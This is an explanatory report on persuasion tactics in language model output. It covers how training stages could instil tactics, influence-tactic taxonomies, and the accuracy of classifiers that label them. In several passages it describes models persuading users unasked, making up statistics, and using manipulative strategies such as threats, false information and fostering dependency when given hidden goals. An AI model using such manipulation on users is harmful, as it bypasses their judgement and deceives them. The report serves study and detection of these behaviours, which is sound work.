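# Persuasion tactics that language models learn from web text

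## Persuasion, manipulation and how a language model is trained

A language model is a program that writes by predicting, one piece at a time, what text is likely to come next. Developers train these models on enormous collections of writing, much of it from the web. A good deal of that writing, such as advertisements, opinion columns, product reviews and forum advice, is meant to persuade and is full of persuasion tactics. In this report, a tactic is any recognisable way of trying to change what someone believes or does, such as citing an expert or pointing out what most other people do. The same tactics appear in chat assistants' answers, including answers to people who only wanted information or advice.

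*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) gives a short example. A student tells an assistant that depression is getting in the way of coursework and that nobody seems to understand, and asks what to do. The reply opens with sympathy and tells the student that they are not alone, since more than 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode. It then cites a survey finding that demand for campus counselling has risen 40% in a few years, and ends by recommending that the student ask whether the school makes any allowance for mental health.

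This is ordinary, kindly advice, and it contains at least three tactics. The 20 million figure is social proof, an appeal to the number of other people in the same position. The 40% figure is a statistic from an unnamed survey, used as evidence. The sympathy is reassurance, which can make a reader more willing to take the advice that follows. Poungpeth and colleagues call it spontaneous persuasion when a model uses such tactics without being instructed to persuade. The names of the tactics come from taxonomies, which are lists of tactics with definitions that researchers use as labels. Poungpeth and colleagues went on to apply one taxonomy to thousands of simulated conversations.

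### Persuasion and manipulation

Some writers use "persuasion" for every form of influence, including threats, and others only for influence through reasons. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) take a position in between, defining persuasion as influence on a belief or action that the person could, at least in theory, resist. They call it rational when it supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulative when it exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making.

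Philosophers have had trouble defining manipulation precisely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of their attempts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing the target's reasoning, tricking the target into a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or applying pressure short of coercion. All of these accounts face counterexamples. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, describes manipulation as often covert, but nagging and peer pressure happen in plain view and need not involve a trick. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body work more through feeling than argument, even on people who learn nothing new from them, yet they are not obviously manipulative.

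A practical solution is to accept any of the accounts, so that manipulation is influence that works by deceiving, pressuring or exploiting a person rather than by giving reasons. This definition doesn't explain what the cases have in common, which is a problem for a theory of manipulation but matters less for sorting texts.

The word "manipulation" is hard to apply to language models because it usually implies a purpose, and whether a model has purposes is an open question. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) avoids this problem with a definition that does not require the manipulator to have any intent. El-Sayed and colleagues likewise define manipulation by what an output is likely to do to a reader.

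The reply to the student shows how a text can contain a persuasion tactic without manipulating anyone. If the 20 million figure is accurate, it gives the student a reason to doubt their belief that nobody understands. If the model made the figure up, the sentence is deceptive. A researcher labelling tactics would call it social proof either way.

Framing is harder to judge. Patients seem more willing to choose an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than one described as having a 10% fatality rate, although both descriptions mean the same thing. Because a surgeon has to choose some wording, some philosophers conclude that choosing it deliberately cannot be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers an analogy against this argument. Some jostling is unavoidable in a packed subway car, but that does not excuse a passenger who shoves a rival for a job out through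 the closing doors. Speakers also mix good reasons with improper influence. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits but also shames the client's body.

### Attempts and effects

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) defines a persuasion attempt as content that apparently aims to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) lists the signs of an attempt: the model advocates a position, gives one-sided arguments or uses rhetorical techniques to influence the user. A persuasive effect, by contrast, is a measured change in what a reader believes or does.

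If the student had booked a counselling appointment the day before, the 40% figure would have no effect, but the reply would still contain the tactic. Poungpeth and colleagues warn that when their own labels identify a technique in a message, this does not mean that the message persuades.

Measuring an effect on readers requires a comparison group. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had participants rate a belief from 0 to 100, discuss the topic with a model for at least five exchanges, and then give their final view. Participants could also commit to acting on that view, in one task with money. A control group read information cards instead. The cards also favoured one side, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to slanted information. The researchers call the change relative to the control group "efficacy". They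 separately counted how often manipulative cues appeared in the model's messages, which they call "propensity".

Counting attempts takes far fewer resources than measuring effects, and it avoids exposing people to material such as arguments for joining a terrorist group. Kowal and colleagues add that a message that fails with one reader may succeed with another. Counting attempts also has a moral justification, because if manipulation wrongs a person by bypassing their judgement, it does so even when it fails. Akbulut and colleagues call this "process harm" and distinguish it from "outcome harm", the damage that follows when a changed belief or action goes against the person's interests.

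Honest persuasion can also end badly. For example, good evidence might convince someone to cook a child a nutritious meal without knowing about the child's allergy. So a count of tactics is evidence about a text, but it doesn't show how the text affected its readers or whether they were better or worse off.

### How a model is trained

Training has several stages, and each could introduce, strengthen or weaken a persuasion tactic. Before training begins, developers collect and filter text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes teams that remove duplicates and harmful content and adjust the balance of topics and sources. A filter that removed low-quality shop pages, for instance, would also remove the sales tactics on them.

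In pretraining, the model processes this text while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to give a higher probability to whatever came next in the text. The trained model then assigns a probability to each possible continuation, given the preceding words. After "Hurry, offer ends", for example, the word "soon" becomes likely. The model learns this without anyone labeling the phrase as an appeal to urgency. It also learns the phrase's register, which is the type of text, defined by situation and purpose, in which such wording occurs.

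Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given the student's message, it might write a helpful reply, a second message from the student, or the rest of a forum page. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes base models as generally not yet suited to practical applications. Base models are the natural place to look for tactics that came from the web, but many developers now complicate this by adding a stage called midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and the later stages, often with some text already written as instructions and responses.

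*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Midtraining used another 100 billion tokens, in which the developers deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning. The developers then used 50 or 100 billion more to train the models to handle long documents. The base models are the result of all three stages, so a persuasion tactic in their output need not come from a web page.

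Fine-tuning continues the training with the same calculation as pretraining, but on a much smaller set of chosen examples. When these are requests paired with good responses, it is called instruction tuning, which *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) credits with encouraging models to follow instructions. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this stage brings out and formats abilities more than it creates them. If that is also true of persuasion tactics, the example responses mainly select among habits that the base model already has. For example, if the responses reassure before they advise and avoid sales talk, the model should reassure more often and use less sales talk.

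Fine-tuning can also bring in habits from another model. In distillation, developers train a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. The student may then imitate the teacher's tactics, whatever its own web text contained.

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Formally, the aim is to find the model settings $\theta$ that maximise the average reward,

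$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\theta}}[R(x)],$$

where $x$ is a response drawn from the model and $R(x)$ is its score. For mathematics or code, the score can come from an automatic check. For advice it usually comes from human preferences: people choose between pairs of responses, and a second model, trained on their choices, predicts which responses people will like. A cheaper relative, direct preference optimisation, trains on the pairs without that second model.

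Training can change which persuasion tactics a model uses without anyone involved thinking about persuasion. If raters tend to prefer replies with a statistic in them, statistics will become more common, and if they mark down flattery, it will become rarer. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), however, reinforcement learning reshapes the attempts a model already makes and cannot reinforce one it never makes. A tactic that does not appear in the sampled responses earns no score, so the model has to learn it at an earlier stage.

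After a model is trained, a company that builds a product on it can add written instructions and filters. An instruction to sell subscriptions may prompt it to use persuasion tactics without any change to the model itself, and tactics prompted this way are not spontaneous.

### Three meanings of "absorb"

When people say that a model has absorbed a tactic from its training text, they may mean that it can produce the tactic when asked, that it produces the tactic unasked, or that it uses the tactic about as often as the training text does. These claims need different evidence.

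The ability to produce a tactic on request is the easiest to test. A researcher can ask for a fundraising letter that uses social proof and check whether the letter does. A base model may not follow the request, so it needs the opening lines of such a letter to continue. Success shows that the model has the ability, but not which stage of training produced it. Failure doesn't establish that the model lacks the ability, because later training may have taught it to refuse, so the test needs a separate check for refusals, like the one Kowal and colleagues use.

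To show that a model uses a tactic without being asked, a researcher needs a prompt that doesn't call for persuasion. Chang and colleagues removed the instruction to persuade from an existing test, leaving a simulated user who doubts some claim. The studies by Akbulut and colleagues include a condition in which the model has a hidden goal but isn't told to use manipulative cues. Tactics that appear in that condition are unasked only in a weak sense, since the model still has a side to argue.

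A count of the persuasion tactics a model uses without being asked also needs a baseline, such as human answers to the same questions. To learn what the later training stages changed, researchers should compare a base model with its own post-trained version. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) makes this comparison for writing style by giving both models the same opening text and keeping the subject area, model family and length constant.

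The claim about rates is the most demanding. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, offers a measure for features of style that carries over to tactics, the amplification ratio:

$$AR(f) = \frac{\text{rate of feature } f \text{ in the model's output}}{\text{rate of } f \text{ in its training corpus}},$$

with both rates counted per 1,000 words. A ratio of 1 is a match, a higher one means that the model overuses the feature, and a lower one means that it underuses it.

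The ratio can mislead when a model writes a different mix of text from the one it trained on. Suppose a tenth of a corpus is advertising, with 5 appeals to urgency per 1,000 words, and the other nine-tenths have 0.5. The corpus as a whole then has 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 per 1,000 words. A model that reproduced both kinds of text perfectly would score about 5.3 when writing advertisements and about 0.53 when writing anything else. It would seem to amplify appeals to urgency in advertisements and suppress them elsewhere, even though it had only matched the rate for each kind of text. Mahapatra calls this context shift, because people mostly ask assistants for explanatory prose, which is a narrow part of what the models trained on. The fair baseline for an advice-giving assistant is therefore the rate in human advice within the corpus, not the corpus average.

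Even a ratio of 1 against the right baseline is only a correlation. Showing that the training text caused the behaviour requires changing the text and training again. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) lays out the steps: choose test items on which the model shows the behaviour, find the training documents that seem relevant to them, alter those documents, retrain from a saved copy of the model, and compare the new model with the old one. For tactics, this could mean deleting every expert citation from a batch of health articles and seeing whether the retrained model cites experts less. *Rewriting History* also points out that the altered text can be a real cause without being the only one, so the behaviour does not have to disappear.

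The experiment would give stronger evidence if it varied the amount of altered text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) varies the share of altered training tokens from 0.001% to 5%. If a model's use of a tactic rose with the share of text containing it, chance would be a poor explanation.

Experiments like these require the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. Ettinger and colleagues publish both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that information about how most advanced models are developed is limited. Outside researchers can test whether a closed commercial assistant produces a tactic on request and whether it does so unasked, but they can only infer whether its rate of use follows its training text.

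## How social psychologists have listed influence tactics

Each of these tests needs a list of tactics to look for. Researchers who study language models mostly take their lists from psychology, sociology and management research, where people have been compiling them since the 1950s. The compilers wanted to explain how people influence each other, such as why employees obey a manager or how a parent gets a child to do homework. The choice of list can change how persuasive a model seems to be.

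### Power, compliance and the workplace

In 1959, the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven published one of the earliest lists, which has five "bases of power", or reasons why one person can influence another. A manager who can hand out promotions has reward power, and one who can fire people has coercive power. Legitimate power comes from a person's rank or position. Patients follow a doctor's advice because of the doctor's expert power, and a mentor has referent power over an apprentice who wants to be like them. Boster (1977), in *An Empathy Model of Compliance-Gaining Message Selection*, compares this list with Herbert Kelman's scheme, whose three headings are the persuader's power, attractiveness and credibility. French and Raven's list splits power into reward and punishment and adds legitimacy.

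All five bases describe the persuader more than the message. A chat assistant can't promote or fire anyone, so a researcher labelling its replies has to turn each base into a kind of statement, such as a promise or a warning.

Marwell and Schmitt (1967), in *Compliance-Gaining Behavior*, gave a preliminary list of sixteen strategies people use to get others to do things. Suppose a father wants his son to study. He can promise a reward, threaten a punishment, or predict that good or bad marks will bring their own consequences ("positive" and "negative expertise"). He can put the boy in a good mood first, give him a present before asking, remind him of past favours, or keep punishing him until he gives in. He can argue that it is immoral not to study, or ask the boy to do it for his father's sake. The other six strategies come in pairs. The father can tell the boy that he will feel better or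 worse about himself, that a good person would study or only a bad one would not, and that people he values will think more or less of him.

To test the list, the two sociologists wrote a message for each strategy in each of four imaginary situations. They asked 608 undergraduates which of the 64 messages they would use. They applied factor analysis, a statistical method for identifying answers that rise and fall together, and found five groups: rewards, punishments, expertise, appeals to personal commitments, and appeals to impersonal commitments.

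Boster argues that they misread this result. The analysis shows which strategies the same people are willing to use, not whether the strategies are alike. If polite people reject both threats and appeals to shame, the two will end up in one group even if their wording has little in common. A survey of persuaders can't settle whether a promise belongs under "reward", because that is a question about meaning. Boster reanalysed the data and could explain the students' choices with a single dimension, which was how pleasant or hurtful they expected the listener to find the message. The students also only reported what they would say, and nobody checked whether they said it.

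According to *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), David Kipnis and colleagues asked 165 lower-level managers to describe a time when they had got their way with a boss, a colleague or a subordinate. They found 370 tactics in the answers and sorted them into 14 categories. The categories overlapped a good deal, so the team wrote a 58-item questionnaire and used factor analysis to reduce the items to eight dimensions: assertiveness, ingratiation, rationality, sanctions, exchange, upward appeals, blocking and coalitions.

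Gary Yukl and Cecilia Falbe revised this list using reports from the targets of influence as well as from the people exerting it. Their version has nine tactics, and Yukl and later co-workers added two more. The eleven are:

- rational persuasion, which uses reasoning and evidence
- apprising, which points out how the target would benefit personally
- inspirational appeals to the target's values and ideals
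- consultation, which asks the target to improve or help plan the proposal
- collaboration, which offers help or resources
- ingratiation, or praise that accompanies a request
- personal appeals to friendship
- exchange, which offers something in return
- coalition tactics, which enlist other people's support
- legitimating tactics, which invoke authority, policy or custom
- pressure, which covers demands, threats and frequent checking

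The tactics on this list vary in how well they work. A review of 49 samples, which Deaconu and colleagues summarise, linked rational persuasion and five other tactics to better results at work. It found no significant effect for exchange or coalitions, and found that pressure reliably made results worse.

### Cialdini's principles

Robert Cialdini, a social psychologist, studied people who persuade for a living, partly by joining training programmes for salespeople and fundraisers. His book *Influence* (1984) sorted the tactics he saw under six principles. People tend to return favours (reciprocity) and to act in line with what they have already said or done (commitment and consistency). They copy what others do (social proof), agree with people they like (liking), defer to experts and officials (authority), and want things that seem to be running out (scarcity). He later added unity, the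 influence of a shared identity, such as family or nationality.

These principles name tendencies in the reader, so a researcher has to decide which wordings take advantage of them. Those decisions can stray far from the original idea. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes 48 strategies found in misleading claims, and its compilers placed 21 of them under Cialdini's principles. They put cherry-picking, false dichotomies and loaded questions under commitment and consistency, reasoning that the principle relates to people's preference for information that confirms what they believe. A salesperson who gets a customer to agree to something small before asking for something large uses the same principle quite differently. The compilers put none of the 48 strategies under reciprocity, probably because returning a favour takes an exchange between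 people and they were working with single claims.

### Two routes to persuasion

Some studies group tactics by how much thought they require of the reader. This grouping comes from the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, where "elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. On the model's central route, a reader weighs the arguments and is persuaded if they hold up. On the peripheral route, the reader relies on a simple cue, such as how confident the writer sounds or how many reasons there are. Someone about to buy a laptop might work through a review's battery measurements, while someone idly browsing might notice only the five-star rating. People are more likely to take the central route when the matter affects them and they have the time and knowledge to think about it. According to the model, opinions formed that way last longer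 and better predict what people will do.

Chen and Yang (2021) used this distinction in *Weakly-Supervised Hierarchical Models for Predicting Persuasion Strategies* to list eight tactics, which they applied to online requests for loans and free pizza. They treated commitment, emotion, politeness, reciprocity and scarcity as tactics that let readers decide by simple rules, and credibility, evidence and impact as tactics that require readers to judge the request on its merits. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) applies the same eight labels to messages that models wrote to persuade, and finds mostly evidence, credibility and impact. This would suggest that the models were appealing to careful thought.

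That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the route depends on the reader. A careful reader can weigh a doctor's endorsement as evidence, while a hurried one can accept it without thinking further. Textbooks often give source credibility as an example of a peripheral cue, but Chen and Yang class it as an appeal to the merits. They also class "I haven't ate a meal in two days" as scarcity, and so as a shortcut, even though a person deciding whether to buy a stranger a pizza ought to consider it.

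### The 40-technique list and its extension

In 2024, Yi Zeng and colleagues published a list of 40 techniques, which researchers have used on model output more than any other list. It draws distinctions that the older lists don't. For example, citing a specialist is "expert endorsement", citing a major newspaper is "authority endorsement", and quoting an ordinary person's experience is "non-expert testimonial". Describing what most people do is "social proof", and describing what family or society expects of someone is an "injunctive norm". Poungpeth and colleagues applied the list to simulated conversations and grouped its techniques into 15 broader families.

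Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, extended the list to 42 for experiments in which a model plays a prosecutor. They divided it into 31 "aligned" strategies, which they consider acceptable, and 11 "misaligned" ones. Four of the misaligned strategies are distortive: false information, misrepresentation, false promises and rumours. The other seven are coercive. These include threats, social punishment, discouragement and creating dependency, all from the original list, and three new labels that replace a single older one, "exploiting weakness":

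- Belief coercion means dictating what the other person should believe or decide.
- Authority impersonation means speaking as an official body in order to give an order.
- Procedural manipulation means misstating the rules of a decision, for instance by shifting the burden of proof.

Wei and colleagues also separate two kinds of falsehood that the original list does not clearly distinguish. Their prosecutor receives a fixed set of evidence, so a claim with no basis in that set is false information, and a distorted account of something in it is misrepresentation. Without such a set, a labeller would have to find out whether each claim is true.

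The 31 acceptable strategies include time pressure (giving someone little time in order to push them into a choice), appeals to guilt and fear, and priming, whose definition mentions "subtle, often unconscious" activation of thoughts. Some of these can amount to manipulation, and a stricter list would classify them as misaligned. Conversely, the misaligned strategies can cover harmless advice. The definition of belief coercion includes asserting "the decision the receiver ought to reach", which, read literally, applies to telling a user with chest pain to call an ambulance. Readers therefore need to know which strategies a model used, not only how many were misaligned.

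Readers are likely to confuse "reciprocity" on this list with Cialdini's term. Here it means adapting to someone's arguments or way of speaking, sometimes by restating what they have said. Cialdini's reciprocity, doing something for a person in the hope of getting something back, is closer to the technique called "favor". An assistant with a high rate of reciprocity in its answers often echoes the user, but it may or may not trade favours.

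### One reply under three lists

Suppose someone tells an assistant they are embarrassed that they haven't seen a dentist for three years, and asks whether they should go. The left column below contains an invented reply, in order, and the other columns show one reasonable way to label it.

| Reply | Cialdini's principles | Yukl's tactics | 40-technique list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling embarrassed after three years away makes sense. | none | none | reciprocity |
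| Most adults have a check-up every year, | social proof | none | social proof |
| and dentists recommend it. | authority | rational persuasion | expert endorsement |
| Early decay often doesn't hurt, so if you wait for pain, a small filling can become a root canal. | none | rational persuasion, apprising | logical appeal, framing |
| You've already done the hard part by asking. | commitment and consistency | ingratiation | encouragement |
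| What would make it easier to book? | none | consultation | reflective thinking |

The same short reply contains three of Cialdini's principles, four of Yukl's tactics, or seven of the 40 techniques, depending on the list used. Three of its six parts contain a tactic under Cialdini's principles, four under Yukl's list, and all six under the longest list. If one year's count used Cialdini's principles and the next year's used the 40 techniques, someone comparing them could conclude that assistants had become far more persuasive even though their replies had not changed.

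Another labeller could also disagree with this table. They might label the remark about the hard part "affirmation" or "complimenting" instead of "encouragement". The warning about the root canal could count as either a "negative emotion appeal" or a threat, because Wei and colleagues include negative consequences in both definitions. It could therefore be classified as either acceptable or misaligned persuasion.

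### Overlapping categories

Complaints about overlap between strategies go back to the early lists. Boster describes a father telling his son, "Your friends would be proud of you if you did well in math." This counts as both positive esteem, because people the boy values would think better of him, and positive expertise, because complying leads to good consequences. Still, Boster credits the scheme with wide coverage. Later researchers applied it to eleven new situations and found a suitable message for every strategy in each one.

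By 1994 there were so many lists that the communication researchers Kathy Kellermann and Tim Cole tried to combine them. They said the field was in "taxonomic disorder" and argued that its categories overlapped and lacked clear, shared definitions. Their combined list reduced more than 820 strategies to 64, but some of them still overlap. *ISIS′ grammar of persuasion of hatred* (Fanani, Setiawan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates each of the 64 with a sentence. Its example of "assertion" is "I want that work finished this night", and its example of a separate strategy called "I want" is "I want to go home now".

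Daniel O'Keefe's reply to Kellermann and Cole, in the same volume of the journal, discussed moving from strategies to the features of messages. In 2003, O'Keefe argued that defining a type of message by its effects holds back research on persuasion, and that researchers should define it by what is in the message. The 40-technique list mixes the two kinds of definition. "Expert endorsement" is citing a specialist in support of a claim, which anyone can check for in a text. "Creating dependency" is making someone reliant on you so that they are easier to control. That is an effect, and a labeller who has only the text can't see whether it happened.

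Barbara O'Keefe and Bruce Lambert (1993), in *Managing the Flow of Ideas*, objected to giving a whole message a single strategy label, as Marwell and Schmitt's scheme does. They thought people assemble messages from many separate thoughts. In one of the studies they describe, pharmacy students wrote 85 messages to a patient who needed to follow a treatment. The researchers identified 61 kinds of idea in the messages and grouped them into 11 themes. If the students had been choosing between coherent strategies, certain themes should have regularly appeared together, but only 7 of the 55 possible pairs were significantly related, all weakly.

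This is a good reason to label small pieces of text and allow each piece several labels, as in the table above. It is a weaker reason to abandon lists, because someone still has to name the pieces.

Recent researchers have dealt with overlap by merging or dropping labels. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, began with 45 candidates, drawn mainly from Cialdini and from Marwell and Schmitt, and ended with 41 after a trial showed that some, such as moral appeals and appeals to values, were hard to tell apart. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cut its list further. It started with 50 candidates drawn from conversations, had two people use them to label 141 conversations, and kept only those on which the two agreed adequately, which left 25 strategies in 14 categories. Under such a rule, a tactic can be dropped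 because it is hard to recognise, even if models use it often.

*A Multidimensional Scaling Validation of an Inductively-Derived Set of Compliance-Gaining Strategies* (1981) argues that lists built from samples of messages are more valid and reliable than other kinds. *Change My View?* (2026) partly supports this. It compares a list from the research literature with one that a language model built from replies on a forum where people invite others to change their minds. The two lists had similar main categories, but the model's list sorted replies into tighter groups and was slightly better at predicting which ones would persuade. However, one of the final categories combines emotional language, personal attacks and rhetorical questions, so a count of it would be hard to interpret.

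### Requests between people, mostly Americans

The older lists describe how people make requests of one another, often people who know each other and will meet again. This caused difficulty when Deaconu and colleagues rewrote Yukl's eleven tactics as prompts for coding models, and they left out four. Apprising made little sense because it was unclear what a model could gain personally. Consultation and collaboration would have invited the model to give partial guidance or wait for help instead of finishing the job. They dropped coalition tactics because, in a prompt, they were too similar to legitimating tactics.

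Some of the listed tactics can work for an assistant, since a person can benefit from its advice and can be asked for ideas. But an assistant has no real friendship to appeal to, and it can rarely return a favour. If a study finds that models seldom use personal appeals, this may reflect their situation more than their training. The lists also have gaps. For instance, they were not designed to cover the layout of a web page, and other researchers have written separate lists of deceptive designs.

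The early lists were also based on a narrow group of people. Marwell and Schmitt surveyed American undergraduates, Kipnis's team questioned American managers, and Cialdini mostly watched American professionals. A list based on people elsewhere might distinguish duty to parents from duty to an employer, for example, where the 40-technique list has only "injunctive norm" and "loyalty appeals". A study reported by O'Keefe and Lambert offers a little evidence that a shared list is possible. American and Japanese students wrote 228 messages telling a fellow student that an honour society had rejected them, and the researchers could describe all of the messages with 21 kinds of idea. However, they derived those kinds from both groups' messages, so the study doesn't show what a list based on the Americans alone would have missed.

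### Is giving reasons a tactic?

The lists differ on whether they include plain argument. Cialdini's principles, which are about shortcuts, do not include it. Neither did French and Raven's original five bases, although Raven later added "informational power" for influence that comes from the content of a message. But Kipnis's managers reported using reasoning to get what they wanted, and Yukl's list includes rational persuasion. Kellermann and Cole's 64 strategies include one called "logical empirical". The 40-technique list has both "evidence-based persuasion", which uses data and facts, and "logical appeal", which uses reasoning and may contain little information.

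There are good grounds for including reasons and evidence in a list of influence tactics. Giving reasons can be a very effective way to change someone's mind. A model can also mislead with true reasons by leaving out opposing ones. A list without this tactic would miss an assistant that recommended one medicine by citing only favourable trials.

Logical appeals are hard to label as persuasion because a good answer to almost any question gives reasons. Poungpeth and colleagues found a logical appeal in 68.9% of the models' turns. The figure was 82.0% in conversations based on a forum where people ask for simple explanations, compared with 75.9% for politics. Someone who asks why the sky is blue wants an explanation, so it seems odd to treat the answer as more persuasive than a discussion of taxes. The definition of a logical appeal requires that the reasoning be there "to influence people",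 but a labeller can see only words such as "because" or "so", not the purpose of the reasoning.

The list of 40 techniques also has no label for ordinary conversation. Petrova and colleagues included nine labels for things like greetings and acknowledgements, and these covered 44.0% of the turns by people trying to get a donation to charity. A labeller using the 40 techniques who finds no tactic has to leave the text blank, and may be tempted to stretch a definition instead. Poungpeth and colleagues found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 turns. Readers can't use a rate that close to 100% to tell a pushy assistant from one that explains things clearly.

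It is probably best to keep the labels for reasons and evidence but report them separately from the rest. In the reply about the dentist, leaving out "logical appeal" reduces the highest count from seven to six, and leaving out "rational persuasion" reduces Yukl's from four to three, while Cialdini's stays at three. Comparing models with a baseline of human answers also helps, because a broad definition raises the counts for both. But models may still explain more than people do, and a difference in the total would then look like a difference in how hard they try to persuade.

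## How software labels tactics in text, and how often it errs

Researchers can label a few dozen replies by hand, but for thousands they use a tactic classifier, which is software that takes in a text and returns the tactics it detects. Most recent classifiers are language models prompted with a list of tactics. Developers can also use classifiers to penalise tactics during training or to monitor a live product, so errors matter outside research too. A classifier can label most texts correctly and still give a rate for one tactic that is several times too high.

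### Units and definitions

Researchers must first decide how much text to label at once. Chen and Yang labelled single sentences. Petrova and colleagues labelled whole turns in charity conversations and gave the classifier up to five earlier turns as context. Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, had people mark the exact stretch of text that contained a tactic, from one word to several sentences, and then applied each label to the sentences it covered.

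The rates depend on the unit of text being labelled. In the charity conversations, appeals to norms, morality and values made up 12.6% of the persuaders' turns but appeared in 72% of the conversations, because a conversation counts if even one turn out of about ten contains such an appeal. The unit also limits which tactics a labeller can recognise. Whataboutism, which answers a criticism by pointing to someone else's faults, is hard to identify without the original criticism. Piskorski and colleagues list it, along with red herrings and straw man arguments, among the tactics their annotators found hardest.

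Definitions need rules for telling similar tactics apart. In the Slavic corpus, "casting doubt" attacks a person's competence or credibility, while "questioning the reputation" attacks their moral character. Petrova and colleagues wrote a definition, typical markers and decision rules for each of their 41 strategies. An expert who checked 100 of the resulting labels still disagreed with 16, mostly over similar strategies such as emotional appeal and empathy appeal.

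### How far people agree

Researchers need human labels to test the software against. Chen and Yang trained four research assistants on example sentences and had them all label the same 400 sentences, to see how much they agreed. The assistants then labelled another 1,200 documents on their own. Piskorski and colleagues gave each document to two annotators, and a curator checked and corrected the results.

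The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two labellers would reach by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of texts on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each had assigned the same number of labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

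Suppose two people check 100 replies for appeals to scarcity. Each marks five replies, and they have two of these in common, so they agree on 94 replies. Random labelling at the same rate would produce agreement on 90.5, so kappa is only (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. If neither person marks any reply, the expected agreement $p_e$ is 1 and the formula divides by zero. Kappa is then undefined, and if the sample doesn't contain the tactic, it can't be used to test whether people would recognise it.

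Chen and Yang's assistants agreed with one another at kappas of 0.54 to 0.62, depending on the website, a range researchers conventionally call moderate. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, used only three labels (logical, emotional and credibility appeals) and found a kappa of 0.33 between GPT-4 and a human annotator. When experts disagree about which tactic a sentence uses, some of a classifier's apparent error is uncertainty about the right label.

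### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of the classifier's labels that are right, and recall is the share of true instances that it finds. Suppose experts find an expert endorsement in 20 of 200 replies, and a classifier flags 25 replies, 15 of them correctly. Its precision is 15/25, or 60%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

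In this case F1 is 0.67. A classifier with perfect recall and 50% precision also scores 0.67, and so does one with perfect precision and 50% recall. The first flags twice as many instances as there are, and the second half as many, so a reader can't tell from F1 alone whether a published rate is too high or too low.

When a list has many tactics, researchers average the scores in one of two ways. A macro average gives every tactic equal weight. A micro average pools all the labels first, so common tactics dominate it.

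### Fine-tuned, prompted and probing classifiers

Researchers build a fine-tuned classifier by training a model on texts that people have labelled. Chen and Yang did this with BERT, a small language model often used for sorting text. On requests from the lending site Kiva, its macro F1 rose from 0.29 with 81 labelled sentences to 0.57 with 3,512. A more elaborate version, which also learned from how successful each request was, reached 0.59 on Kiva and 0.76 on a Reddit loan forum. But the researchers had merged the rarest tactics on each site into an "other" category. On the loan forum these were commitment, scarcity and emotion, so the 0.76 doesn't measure how well the classifier could find an appeal to scarcity.

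A prompted classifier needs no training examples. Petrova and colleagues gave a model their whole list of strategies and had it choose a broad category first, then a specific strategy. They ran the same prompt with three models on 10,600 turns. All three models assigned the same strategy to only 34.1% of the turns, and kappa between pairs of models was 0.38 to 0.54. One model labeled guilt appeals in 104 of the 1,017 conversations (about 10%), while the other two labeled them in 35 and 36 (about 3.5%). The three models agreed on only 16 of these conversations.

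Donations were still about 23 percentage points less common in conversations with a guilt appeal, whichever model did the labelling. The labels were good enough to show a relationship but not to measure a rate. The human checks on these labels were also fairly lenient. The expert who confirmed 84 of the 100 reviewed the model's answers instead of labelling the turns blind. A comparison with older human labels gave a kappa of 0.507, but only after the researchers reduced both lists to three broad classes.

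Trained classifiers have sometimes done better than prompted ones. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025) tested both on six persuasion strategies in recorded group interactions. The best BERT-based classifier had an average F1 of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for a prompted GPT-4o mini. Another prompted model had an F1 of only 0.36 but got all six labels right for 67.6% of utterances. Many utterances probably contain few or none of the strategies, so a model can miss many instances and still label most utterances correctly. However, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, cite earlier studies in which fine-tuned BERT models did poorly on unfamiliar datasets while prompted models still did well.

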